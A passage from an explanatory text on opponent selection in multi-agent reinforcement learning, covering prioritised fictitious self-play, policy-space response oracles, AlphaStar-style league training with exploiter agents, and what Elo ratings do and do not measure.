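| Favour hard, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| Favour hard, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| Favour even matches | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Choosing hard opponents more often focuses training on the learner's current weaknesses, but a beginner would then spend most of its games losing to much stronger opponents. Choosing evenly matched opponents more often avoids this but leaves the worst weaknesses until later.

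Both formulas give no weight to an opponent that the learner always beats, so if the learner later forgets how to beat that opponent, it never plays the games that would show it. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trains an agent for a card game with chance and hidden cards, guards against this in two ways. It uses the even-match formula with a minimum weight of 0.01, and for 30% of its draws it ignores the weights and picks any opponent with equal probability. It estimates each win rate from the last 50 games and keeps the same opponent for 64 games in a row. In a large pool, these safeguards leave fewer games for evenly matched opponents. With one such opponent and 99 snapshots that the agent always beats, the even match would come up in only about 14% of draws.

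Favouring hard opponents can do more than save games. Suppose that the disc game's pool already has snapshots spread evenly around the whole rim. Under equal weights they cancel out, and so they do when the program favours even matches, because snapshots on opposite sides of the disc get the same weight. Neither rule tells the learner which way to move. With the hard weighting and p = 1, the average opponent lies a quarter turn clockwise of the learner and half as far from the centre. The best direction against it is another quarter turn clockwise, which points from the learner straight at the centre. A learner that takes small steps therefore approaches the equilibrium, whereas training against a copy of itself pushed it outwards. (A learner that jumped all the way to the best response would land on the opposite side of the rim, as exploitable as before.)

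This works only because the pool covers the rim. PFSP reweights the opponents already in the pool and cannot add new ones. If every snapshot lies less than half a turn behind the learner, none of them beats it, and changing the weights only changes which of them it plays most often.

There is little experimental evidence for PFSP on its own. *Syllabus* (2024) compared plain self-play, equal weights and PFSP in a simple game of laser tag and found no difference, but the pool gained only one snapshot every 800 updates in a run of 4,000, and the test opponent acted at random. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr ran a more useful test in *FootsiesGym* (2026), using a minimalist fighting game. They trained five agents with PFSP, five with each of two versions of PPO, and five with the regularisation method *EMAgnet*. They then had all the agents play each other, with 2,400 games for each pair of methods,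 and trained new opponents against each frozen agent.

The methods' ranking in direct matches differed from their ranking by exploitability. PFSP beat the other three methods in direct matches. Against the newly trained opponents, it did significantly better than *EMAgnet* but not significantly better than either version of PPO. *EMAgnet* beat both PPO versions in direct matches but was the most consistently exploited. McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods only lightly and make no definitive claim about which is best.

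In the same experiment, the pool lacked a directional special attack, which requires the player to hold the attack button for 15 steps in a row and then release it in a chosen direction. Random play would produce that sequence about 0.001% of the time. One PPO version used the attack briefly and then stopped, and the other methods, including PFSP, hardly ever used it. So the snapshots in the PFSP pool cannot have given the learner much practice against this attack, however they are weighted.

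### Policy-space response oracles

PFSP looks only at the learner's own results. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also use the results between the other members of the pool. The method treats each saved policy as if it were a single move in a small game, and it repeats four steps:

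1. Play all the saved policies against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Calculate weights for the policies from the table, typically a Nash equilibrium of the small game.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those weights, until it approximates a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and fill in its results.

The "oracle" in the name is whatever learning algorithm carries out the third step. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the method finishes quickly.

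| Policies in the pool | Equilibrium weights | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | All on rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | All on paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Nothing gains anything |

Fictitious play would be slower at the second stage. It would train against half rock and half paper, and the best response to that is paper again. PSRO gives rock no weight because paper is always the better choice, at least until scissors is added. In the disc game, PSRO needs at most four agents before their equilibrium mixture sits exactly at the centre, whereas four rounds of fictitious play leave an exploitability of 0.5. Each of the four agents alone still has an exploitability of 1, so here too only the mixture is protected.

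Other training methods are special cases with different weights. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the repeated best responses that circle the disc in four steps. With equilibrium weights and exact best responses, the method must reach an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, because each round adds a new strategy unless none can gain. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to add every strategy in the game. McAleer and colleagues suggest that it often needs far fewer in large games, because big parts of such games can be reached only through weak moves.

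Equilibrium weights narrow training again, because a policy that trains only against equilibrium opponents learns nothing about situations those opponents never reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the pool, however weak, a minimum share of the games. In Leduc hold'em, the small poker game, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the probability evenly over the whole pool.

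### Overfitting to a training partner

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents adapt to the partner they trained with. They used another laser-tag game, in which two agents with a limited view move around a grid and score a point each time they tag the other. They trained a pair of agents together, repeated the training several times with different random starts, and then had agents from different runs play each other. All the agents were trained the same way, so an unfamiliar partner was on average as strong as the familiar one.

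On the smallest laser-tag map, partners who had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points, while strangers scored 20.0, a loss of 34.2%. On the map with the most hidden from view, the total fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 71.7%. In a game of collecting apples, where the agents hardly needed to react to each other, the loss was only 0.3%. These results show that an agent's score can depend heavily on quirks of the one opponent it knows. The laser-tag losses don't measure exploitability, though, because being tagged carried no penalty and so the game is not zero-sum.

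A faster, approximate version of PSRO reduced the losses to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the other. This version trains a fixed number of policies at the same time, each against a mixture of the ones below it. Using only the top policy instead of the mixture raised the loss on the smallest map to 14.7% but lowered it slightly on the other, to 11.8%.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its approximate version with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc hold'em. The exploitability of their two methods fell sooner but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. However, PSRO won more from a set of fixed opponents, some of them weak. The researchers thought that neural fictitious self-play learned more accurate mixtures deep in the game because it averages move by move, while PSRO mixes whole policies. They suspected that PSRO's policies had learned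 to recognise flawed opponents and adjust during play.

### The cost of the table

A pool of 100 policies in a symmetric two-player game has 4,950 pairings. Playing 1,000 games per pairing is enough to measure each win rate to within about three percentage points, but filling the table this way takes almost 5 million games. Adding another policy takes 100,000 more. With more players the table grows much faster, because it needs an entry for every combination of policies. Five players with ten policies each need 100,000 entries. The approximate version of PSRO avoids storing the table by adjusting the weights as results come in.

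In large games, most of the computation usually goes into training. Each round must produce a nearly complete best response before the next can begin, and a policy that starts from scratch has to relearn the basics every time. McAleer and colleagues sped this up with a pipeline in which several policies train at once, each against an equilibrium mixture of the policies below it. Only the lowest policy still in training can become permanent, and it does so when it stops improving. Because that policy faces a fixed set of opponents, the original convergence guarantee still holds, and the policies above it have already done some training by the time they become the lowest. After 820,000 games of Barrage, the small variant of Stratego, the resulting mixture won 71% of its games against existing programs.

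The approximate version by Lanctot and colleagues lacks this protection. Its lower policies keep changing even after their performance has levelled off, which disrupts every policy above them. McAleer and colleagues found that it almost never converged in small random games unless they gradually reduced the learning rate.

### Training on strengths

PSRO stops learning once the pool contains an equilibrium. In the disc game, this happens when the mixture reaches the centre, even if the agents lie well inside the rim and so win little from weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted the pool to keep growing more varied after that point, so that it could fully exploit weak opponents too.

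Their method, rectified Nash response, is nearly the reverse of favouring hard opponents. Each policy with any weight in the equilibrium trains a successor, which plays only against the policies its parent beats or ties with. They describe this as amplifying strengths and ignoring weaknesses. In a pool of rock, paper and scissors played imperfectly, training rock against scissors makes it a purer rock. Training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and the same correction applied to all three would pull them towards the middle. This pull makes a single learner safer in the disc game, but it makes a pool less varied.

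Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player with the most areas wins the game. Differentiable Lotto is a similar but smooth game in which players position servers to attract nearby customers. To compare two pools, the researchers scored each pool's best mixture of agents against the other's. Rectified Nash response beat self-play, equal weights and ordinary equilibrium weights in both games, over a wide range of training budgets. Equal weights and equilibrium weights did about equally well. Self-play did worst when its pool contained only its final agent, but when the pool contained every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed both equal and equilibrium weights in Blotto.

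The budgets covered training but not filling the payoff table. The comparison also measures only how the pools perform against each other, and an outside opponent might beat all of them.

McAleer and colleagues showed how that can happen by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors. The new move beats each of the others, but scores only 0.4 for a win, compared with 1 for an ordinary win. Always playing it is the equilibrium. Starting from rock, rectified Nash response adds paper and then scissors, as PSRO does, and gives all three equal weight. Rock then trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Against that mixture, rock scores 0.5 and the new move 0.4, so rock's best response is rock. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the method stops without finding the new move, which beats its pool by 0.4 per game. PSRO would train against an equal mixture of all three, where the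 old moves score 0 and the new one 0.4, so it would add the new move at the next step.

The problem does not seem to be confined to one contrived game. McAleer and colleagues report that the method rarely converged on random games with 60 strategies and never reached low exploitability in Leduc hold'em. Muller and colleagues found that its exploitability stayed roughly constant in Kuhn poker, an even smaller poker game, because it kept rediscovering the same policies. They note that Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for symmetric games, whereas the two players in poker have different roles. But the four-move game and the random games were symmetric, and McAleer and colleagues made Leduc hold'em symmetric by training policies that could play either role. The method may still be useful for building a varied pool, but its success in Blotto is weak evidence that the pool will be hard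 to exploit.

### Evolving programs against every earlier winner

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of a growing history to players that are not neural networks. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two or more short programs called warriors run in the same computer memory, each written to make the others crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself elsewhere, or scan the memory for a target. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and altered existing ones. A selection procedure kept the best warrior of each of many behavioural types, so that one early success could not crowd out the rest.

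Kumar and colleagues began with fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by people, they used 1,000 steps of alteration and selection to evolve a new warrior that could beat it. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, so most were specialized to beat their own target.

The main experiment ran for many rounds. Each round evolved a new warrior to do well in a battle that included the frozen winners of all earlier rounds. As in fictitious play, every past winner counts and each newcomer changes the mixture less than the one before, though the method doesn't calculate any weights. Unlike in fictitious play, all the warriors fight in the same memory at once, so a new warrior can do well by surviving while the others destroy each other.

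Kumar and colleagues repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and varied how many previous winners took part. Going from one previous winner to ten reduced the number of three-warrior cycles by 77%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested each winner against 317 human-written warriors and recorded the share that it beat or tied with. That share rose over the rounds for every length of history, including a history of one. In this game, training against only the latest winner produced many cycles but still led to warriors that coped better with unfamiliar opponents. One warrior beat 80.1% of the human-written ones and tied with another 4.4%. Winners from separate runs also became more alike in how they fared against those opponents, although their code did not, which suggests that many runs were moving towards a similar all-round strategy. The human-written warriors are a better test than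 a winner's own ancestors, but nobody wrote them to defeat these particular programs. Kumar and colleagues also did not evolve new warriors against the finished winners to test how easily each could be beaten.

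## League training with dedicated exploiters

A pool of snapshots contains only strategies that the agent itself has played, so no weighting of the pool can prepare the agent for an attack it never learned to use.

DeepMind ran into this problem in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about its StarCraft agent, even fictitious self-play failed to produce strong players. One reason is that some types of army are easier to improve with. An agent practises with these and neglects the rest. The neglected types then do even worse in its games, which gives it more reason to drop them. A player who mastered a neglected type might still win with it.

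League training adds exploiters, agents trained to beat particular other agents rather than to be strong in general. DeepMind compares them to practice partners. A StarCraft player who wants to improve may ask a friend to play one attack over and over, which is useful even if that attack would fail against most other people. The main agent, which is the one the researchers want to keep, has to learn to beat all the other agents, including the exploiters.

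### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of 12 agents that trained at the same time. StarCraft has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 started as networks trained to imitate human players. Frozen copies of them regularly joined the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

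| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Beat everybody | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses that the whole league shares |
| Opponents | 50% all past players, 35% current main agents, 15% players that still cause it trouble | Current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing badly | All past players |
| Adds a copy to the league | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
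| Returns to the human-imitating network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. Main agents and league exploiters chose past players by prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), usually with the weighting that favours hard opponents. The remaining 15% of a main agent's games were against former main agents that it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. If none of these opponents was a problem, the main agent used those games for self-play.

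A newly restarted main exploiter may lose nearly every game and so learn very little. While it wins less than 20% of the time, it plays half of its games against earlier versions of the main agents, favoring evenly matched opponents.

Suppose a main exploiter finds an early attack that beats the main agent in 75% of games. The league stores a copy, and the exploiter starts again from the human-imitating network, so it may find something different. If the league has 500 players and the main agent beats each of the others 95% of the time, equal weights would give the new attack 0.2% of the games against past players. PFSP gives it about 31%, using the squared version of the formula given earlier. Its share shrinks once the main agent learns to defend against it.

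### What the human games contribute

Exploiters can only punish a weakness if they can play the strategy that exposes it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it does worse than before, so training makes it less likely to try again. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

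Human games provide those steps. The starting networks learned first from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, then from 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, they ranked above 84% of human players. During league training, a penalty kept every agent close to the human-imitating network, much as a penalty kept DeepNash close to its reference policy. In some games, the main agents also received extra rewards for following a particular human player's build order (the sequence of the first 20 units and buildings that player made) and for producing the same kinds of units overall.

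The researchers ran shorter experiments to measure the effect of each part, using one map with Protoss on both sides. These lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the full run, and included exploiters only when the experiment was about them.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1020 |
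| The same, with the penalty for straying from it | 1400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's own "very easy" and "elite" opponents are rated 418 and 603. The agent without human data therefore did worse than the "very easy" opponent, though it might have improved with a longer run. Starting from the imitating network raised the rating by 871 points. The penalty and the build orders together added another 520, which shows that human data remained useful after the start of training.

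### Two measures that disagree

In a second set of experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. To check for forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
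|---|---|---|
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | About 70% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | About 70% |

Elo and worst win rate both put the mixture first, but self-play is a close second by Elo and clearly last by worst win rate. Self-play is rated only 21 points below the mixture, so by the paper's rating formula it should win about 48% of games against it. Yet at a typical point in training, some earlier version of the self-play agent could beat the current one more often than not. Fictitious self-play had a much better worst win rate but was rated 376 points below self-play, probably because it spent so many games on opponents it could already beat.

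The worst win rate is a reason to keep PFSP, although this measure covers only past versions of the agent itself. From Elo alone, one could reasonably conclude that PFSP was hardly worth the effort.

Exploiters improved the results further.

| Agents in the league | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
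| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected win rate when each league plays its best mixture of members, much as Balduzzi and colleagues compared pools in Blotto. A league can therefore score well because its exploiters make up for one another's weaknesses, even if its main agent still has weaknesses when it plays alone. The Elo column covers only the main agent, but 20 of the test agents were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. An agent trained with league exploiters had already practised against similar opponents, which may account for some of its gain.

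Other experiments varied the learner instead of its opponents. During training, AlphaStar uses a second network that sees both players' units and estimates the chance of winning. When the researchers hid the opponent's units from this network, the agent's win rate against a fixed group of exploiters fell from 82% to 22%. Two changes to the basic learning algorithm together raised this win rate from 49% to 82%. Letting the agent act faster lowered its Elo rating. The researchers suggest that it then put more effort into controlling individual units and less into learning varied strategies.

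### Cycles in the league and results on the ladder

In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each won at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The smaller number of main agents in the league explains little of this difference. Assuming each main agent saved its copies on schedule, about 1 in 40 groups of three with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about 1 in 19,000 groups of three main agents.

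As training went on, main exploiters had less success and main agents did better against 17 held-out opponents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The held-out results support this, but exploiters would also have less success if they could no longer learn quickly enough to find the remaining weaknesses.

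The final agents played 30 games with each race on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the highest of seven leagues, and above 99.8% of ranked players. Training used 384 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, with 192,000 games running at once.

Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches don't directly measure how well the agents would hold up against an opponent who could play them repeatedly. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost a series to an earlier version, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

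Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found recorded games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with a "cannon rush", which involves building defensive cannons next to the opponent's base early in the game. They blame the losses on poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing. Vinyals and colleagues had already included a cannon rush among their 17 test strategies.

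*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports another sign of narrow play in the same recordings. AlphaStar's Zerg agent built its army from the same four unit types in every game against another Zerg player. Those units may be the best choice, so this isn't necessarily a weakness, but it suggests that a varied league doesn't guarantee varied play by its main agent.

### Variety without exploiters

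A population can provide some variety even if none of its members is trained to find the others' weaknesses. Before AlphaStar, DeepMind had tried this with Capture the Flag in a version of the first-person game Quake III, where two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together. Each agent played with and against others with similar Elo ratings, on a map randomly generated for each game.

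The agents also learned how much to reward themselves for events that earn points in the game, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own reward weights for these events. From time to time, the training program replaced a weak agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one, including its reward weights. This population-based training helps good settings spread, but it also makes the agents more alike. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation of the method.

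Two trained agents scored on average 16 more captures per game than two strong human players. Two professional game testers then played the same pair of agents repeatedly while talking freely to each other. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. This is better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's ladder results, because the testers could look for a weakness and return to it. However, the agents' quick reactions and accurate aim may have made some weaknesses hard to exploit. The agents hit 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for humans. Reducing the agents' accuracy to human level lowered their win rate, though they still won more often than humans did.

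A league needs much less computation if it only adds a fixed set of separately trained policies to the agent's own past versions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes using such a league to train a policy for racing small drones at up to 22 metres per second. During training, 75% of opponents came from the learner's own snapshots, of which there were about 55 by the end. Recent snapshots were sampled more often, with the newest about 37 times as likely to appear as the first. The other 25% of opponents came from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly fast without seeing other drones, and the other 16 came from different stages of a run in which four separate agents learned by racing each other.

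Training took 27 hours on one graphics processor, not counting preparing the fixed league. Geles and colleagues compared the methods in 64,000 simulated races with four drones.

| Training method | Average lap time | Result in the simulated races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without seeing opponents | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races |
| Four separate agents racing each other | 5.02 s | Crashed often against unfamiliar opponents |
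| Own history only | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race on average |
| Own history and the fixed league | 4.96 s | Completed the largest share |

The four agents that had trained together almost never collided, because each had settled on a different line around the track. When one of them raced copies of itself, the average share of the race completed fell to about 60%. Like the laser-tag partners described earlier, they had adapted to the specific agents they trained with.

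The comparison somewhat favours the league-trained policy, because the test races included other policies produced by the same methods as its training opponents. But the league-trained policy also did better than the policy trained only on its own history when each raced seven copies of itself, completing 56% of the distance on average, although both had trained in races of four. Most crashes in the study were collisions, so the results show that training against outside policies can help an agent cope with unfamiliar behaviour, but not how it would fare against a drone trained to make it crash.

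### When the exploiters are too weak

AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from the human-imitating network and become competitive within a day or two. Han and colleagues studied a league whose exploiters could not do this. They reproduced AlphaStar's league for Zerg alone, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

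The main agent kept improving, but in several runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks. At this scale, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to get as much training as AlphaStar's exploiters did before adding a copy of itself to the league. With less training, it could hardly catch up with a main agent that was never reset, and the gap widened over time. The starting network was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset put the exploiter further behind.

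Han and colleagues made several changes:

- They trained six versions of the starting network on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, so that different exploiters could begin with different specialities.
- They let an exploiter continue from an earlier exploiter instead of starting again. The main version of this rule picks one that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, which makes it slightly weaker but still a threat.
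- They wrote rules for a few situations, such as preparing a defence against aircraft after seeing one, and trained the main agent to follow them.
- Late in training, they penalised agents for moving too far from their own versions of about 12 hours earlier.

Week-long experiments tested these changes in combination. The new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger than the one in the copied league, although the league as a whole scored only slightly higher. The penalty for moving too far produced another large gain. In the full run, one main agent and eight exploiters trained for 57 days on 144 graphics processors. The resulting agents won all 24 games against two players ranked Master, the level below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Both Masters played Zerg, which was not their usual race. One Grandmaster observed that the agent was bad at handling several tasks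 at once.

TStarBot-X shows that a league can work with far less computing power, but it needed more human knowledge. It also shows that exploiters must be strong enough to threaten the main agent. Otherwise, the league becomes little more than the main agent's past versions and some weak opponents.

### Telling exploiters where to look

Later StarCraft leagues steered exploiters toward particular strategies. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a Terran agent with about a sixteenth as many simultaneous games per agent as AlphaStar used. They also found that exploiters took longer and longer to succeed, so they started an exploiter from the current main agent and rewarded it for both winning and following a chosen human build order.

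This helped with the reaper rush, an early attack that human players often use. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty discovering the rush and playing it well. Exploiters given the build order learned to play it strongly, and the main agent learned to stop it, even when humans tried it. SCC later beat two top professionals 2–0 each, though they had little time in such short matches to look for other weaknesses.

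Huang and colleagues chose build orders more systematically. They collected 193 from human games and tracked how often the main agent won with each and how closely it followed them. One group of exploiters started from the latest main agent and practised build orders that agent often won with, looking for mistakes in how it controlled its units. Another group started from the human-imitating network and practised build orders that the main agent followed badly, looking for whole strategies it had not explored. Each exploiter kept its build order until it restarted, so it had time to learn it well.

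AlphaStar rewarded agents for matching a build order, but an agent could collect most of the reward by making the common units and skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues stopped the reward at the first mistake and trained the exploiter directly on the correct next item. In a test on six unusual build orders, an exploiter with AlphaStar's reward never got the last item right. With the new method, exploiters that had made everything else correctly also got the last item right 50% to 80% of the time.

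The researchers also trained agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight, and rewarded them for scouting that improved these predictions. They compared the main agents from five leagues after five days of training.

| League | Main agent's worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| With exploiters following random build orders | 12% |
| With prediction and scouting | 19% |
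| With exploiters following selected build orders | 21% |
| With prediction, scouting and selected build orders (ROA-Star) | 50% |

This comparison only pitted main agents against each other, so the strongest would do well even in its worst matchup, whether or not an outside player could exploit it. A broader test used every player, including exploiters, from ten days of the copied league and ten days of ROA-Star. The copied league's main agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its most difficult opponent. ROA-Star's main agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its most difficult opponent. An agent can therefore have a good average win rate and still lose almost every game to some opponent, and the same was true of Elo ratings in AlphaStar's experiments.

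Exploiters can also learn faster by using what the main agent knows. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, developed this idea for video-game studios, whose games change too often for training runs that last weeks. The exploiter plays against a frozen main agent, which has its own estimate Q of how well it will do after each action. At every step before the end of the game, the exploiter's reward becomes

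$$r' = r - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q(s', a)$$

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next position, γ is a discount for later rewards and α sets the strength of the extra reward. The exploiter is rewarded more when the main agent's estimate of its own prospects is low, so it can learn that a move was good before the game ends. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the extra reward so that it is never positive, which keeps the exploiter from prolonging a game to collect more of it.

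They tested this in Ubisoft's sword-fighting game *For Honor*, where an exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its games against the current main agent. In 100 hours, a league with the new reward produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 for a league with an ordinary win-or-lose reward. In a separate comparison of 24-hour runs, the best main agent from the new league won 80% of 1,000 duels against the best one from the ordinary league.

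The extra reward can steer the exploiter away from a winning position if the main agent overestimates its own chances there. Because these estimates are unreliable, Bairamian and colleagues keep α small (0.01 in *For Honor*) so that the final result can still outweigh them. In Connect Four, an agent that relied only on an opponent's imperfect estimates lost most of its games, while one that combined them with the result learned faster than an ordinary agent.

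### What if the exploiters miss something?

The main objection to league training is that it covers only the weaknesses its exploiters can find within their training budget. An exploiter is a learning agent that may get stuck, run out of time or never try the right plan. If it misses a weakness, it gives the main agent no training signal to correct it, and researchers may take the exploiter's failure as evidence of robustness.

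The copied AlphaStar league shows how this can happen. Late in training, its exploiters had lost most of their advantage over the main agent, which suggested, by the earlier reasoning, that the main agent was becoming robust. But a player in the combined pool could beat it 99% of the time. That player may have won partly because it was stronger overall, and the copy had far less computing power than the original. However, the original league's main exploiters also became less successful over time, and human players still beat its main agent with a cannon rush.

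Exploiters can be guided toward strategies that they would hardly ever find alone. Giving them build orders made them better at playing these strategies and made the main agents harder to beat. A league is also useful even if it misses some weaknesses, because each one it repairs leaves fewer for an opponent to find. AlphaStar's experiments support this, since each type of exploiter raised the main agent's rating.

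This is a good reason to use exploiters, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The build orders came from human games, so they help most with attacks people already know. In a game without such records, or against a plan no human has tried, exploiters would again have to search mostly by trial and error. League training also has no guarantee like Robinson's theorem for fictitious play, because its learning agents and reset rules don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

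As a harder test than the ladder, Huang and colleagues invited three professional players to play their agent 20 times each. The games were split into two sessions a week apart, and the players could study recordings between games. Two of them were paid more for winning. The agent started well against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits and tried new strategies. It won 10 games against each of two players and 12 against the third. Unlike one team that played OpenAI Five, none of them found a plan that won every time.

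## What an Elo rating measures and what it leaves out

An Elo rating is a single number, so it can hide a serious weakness, as the average win rate did in the copied AlphaStar league. Arpad Elo designed the system to rank chess players, and researchers now also use it for game-playing agents and language models.

### How results become ratings

The difference between two ratings gives the predicted probability that one player beats the other:

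$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A draw counts as half a win.

| Rating difference | Predicted score of the higher-rated player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |

An Elo prediction depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. If everybody's rating rises by 1,000 points, the predictions stay the same, so a rating of 2,000 in one set of players can't be compared with 2,000 in another.

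After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - P)$$

Here S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, P is the prediction, and K sets the size of the steps. Chess traditionally uses values such as 16 or 32. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a page of the ML-Agents manual, works through a game between two players, A and B, both rated 1200, with K = 16. Each has a predicted score of 0.5, so if A wins, A gains 16 × (1 − 0.5) = 8 points and moves to 1208, while B drops to 1192. Surprising results move the ratings further. A player rated 2100 gains only 2.4 points for beating one rated 1800, but drops 13.6 points for losing.

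The order of the games affects the ratings slightly. If B wins the rematch, B gains 8.4 points as the slightly lower-rated player and finishes at 1200.4, above A's 1199.6, although each has won once. The effect can be larger when an agent plays several strong opponents in a row. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), which rated tool-using language models at chess, therefore shuffled its 300 games into 1,000 random orders and averaged the final ratings.

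When all the results are available at once, there is a better solution. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same S-shaped curve as Elo but fits every rating at the same time. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual version, which chooses the strengths θ that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{games}} \Big[\, y \log \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) + (1 - y) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big) \Big]$$

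where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and y is player i's result. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. Researchers usually add a small penalty for extreme strengths, since a player that won every game would otherwise have an infinite rating. The order of the games makes no difference, which is why *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a Bradley–Terry fit alongside its Elo ratings.

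Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that, if every pair plays equally often, the ratings fit best when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. This makes such a fit easy to check by hand. It also means the ratings depend only on each player's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

### The Elo curve in a training run

Training tools plot an Elo rating because the reward is a poor guide to progress. An agent that always plays copies of itself wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or an expert. Cohen recommends Elo for this reason and describes it as a measure of relative skill within "a given population". Unity's manual says the rating should rise steadily if training is working.

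In Unity's toolkit, the learner and every slot in the opponent window start with the same rating. After each game, the toolkit changes the learner's rating by the actual result minus the predicted result, so K is 1, and changes the opponent's rating by the same amount in the opposite direction. When a new snapshot replaces an old one, the new snapshot starts with the learner's current rating and the toolkit discards the old snapshot's rating, so policies older than the window have no rating.

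In symmetric games such as tennis, matches against the current policy don't affect the Elo curve, because the program adds the change in points to a rating and then subtracts it from the same rating. With the default settings, the current policy is the opponent half the time. The other matches only move points between the learner and its snapshots. The curve can still climb for a whole run because each new snapshot starts at the learner's rating, while an older snapshot with a lower rating drops out. A rising curve therefore shows that the agent keeps beating its recent snapshots.

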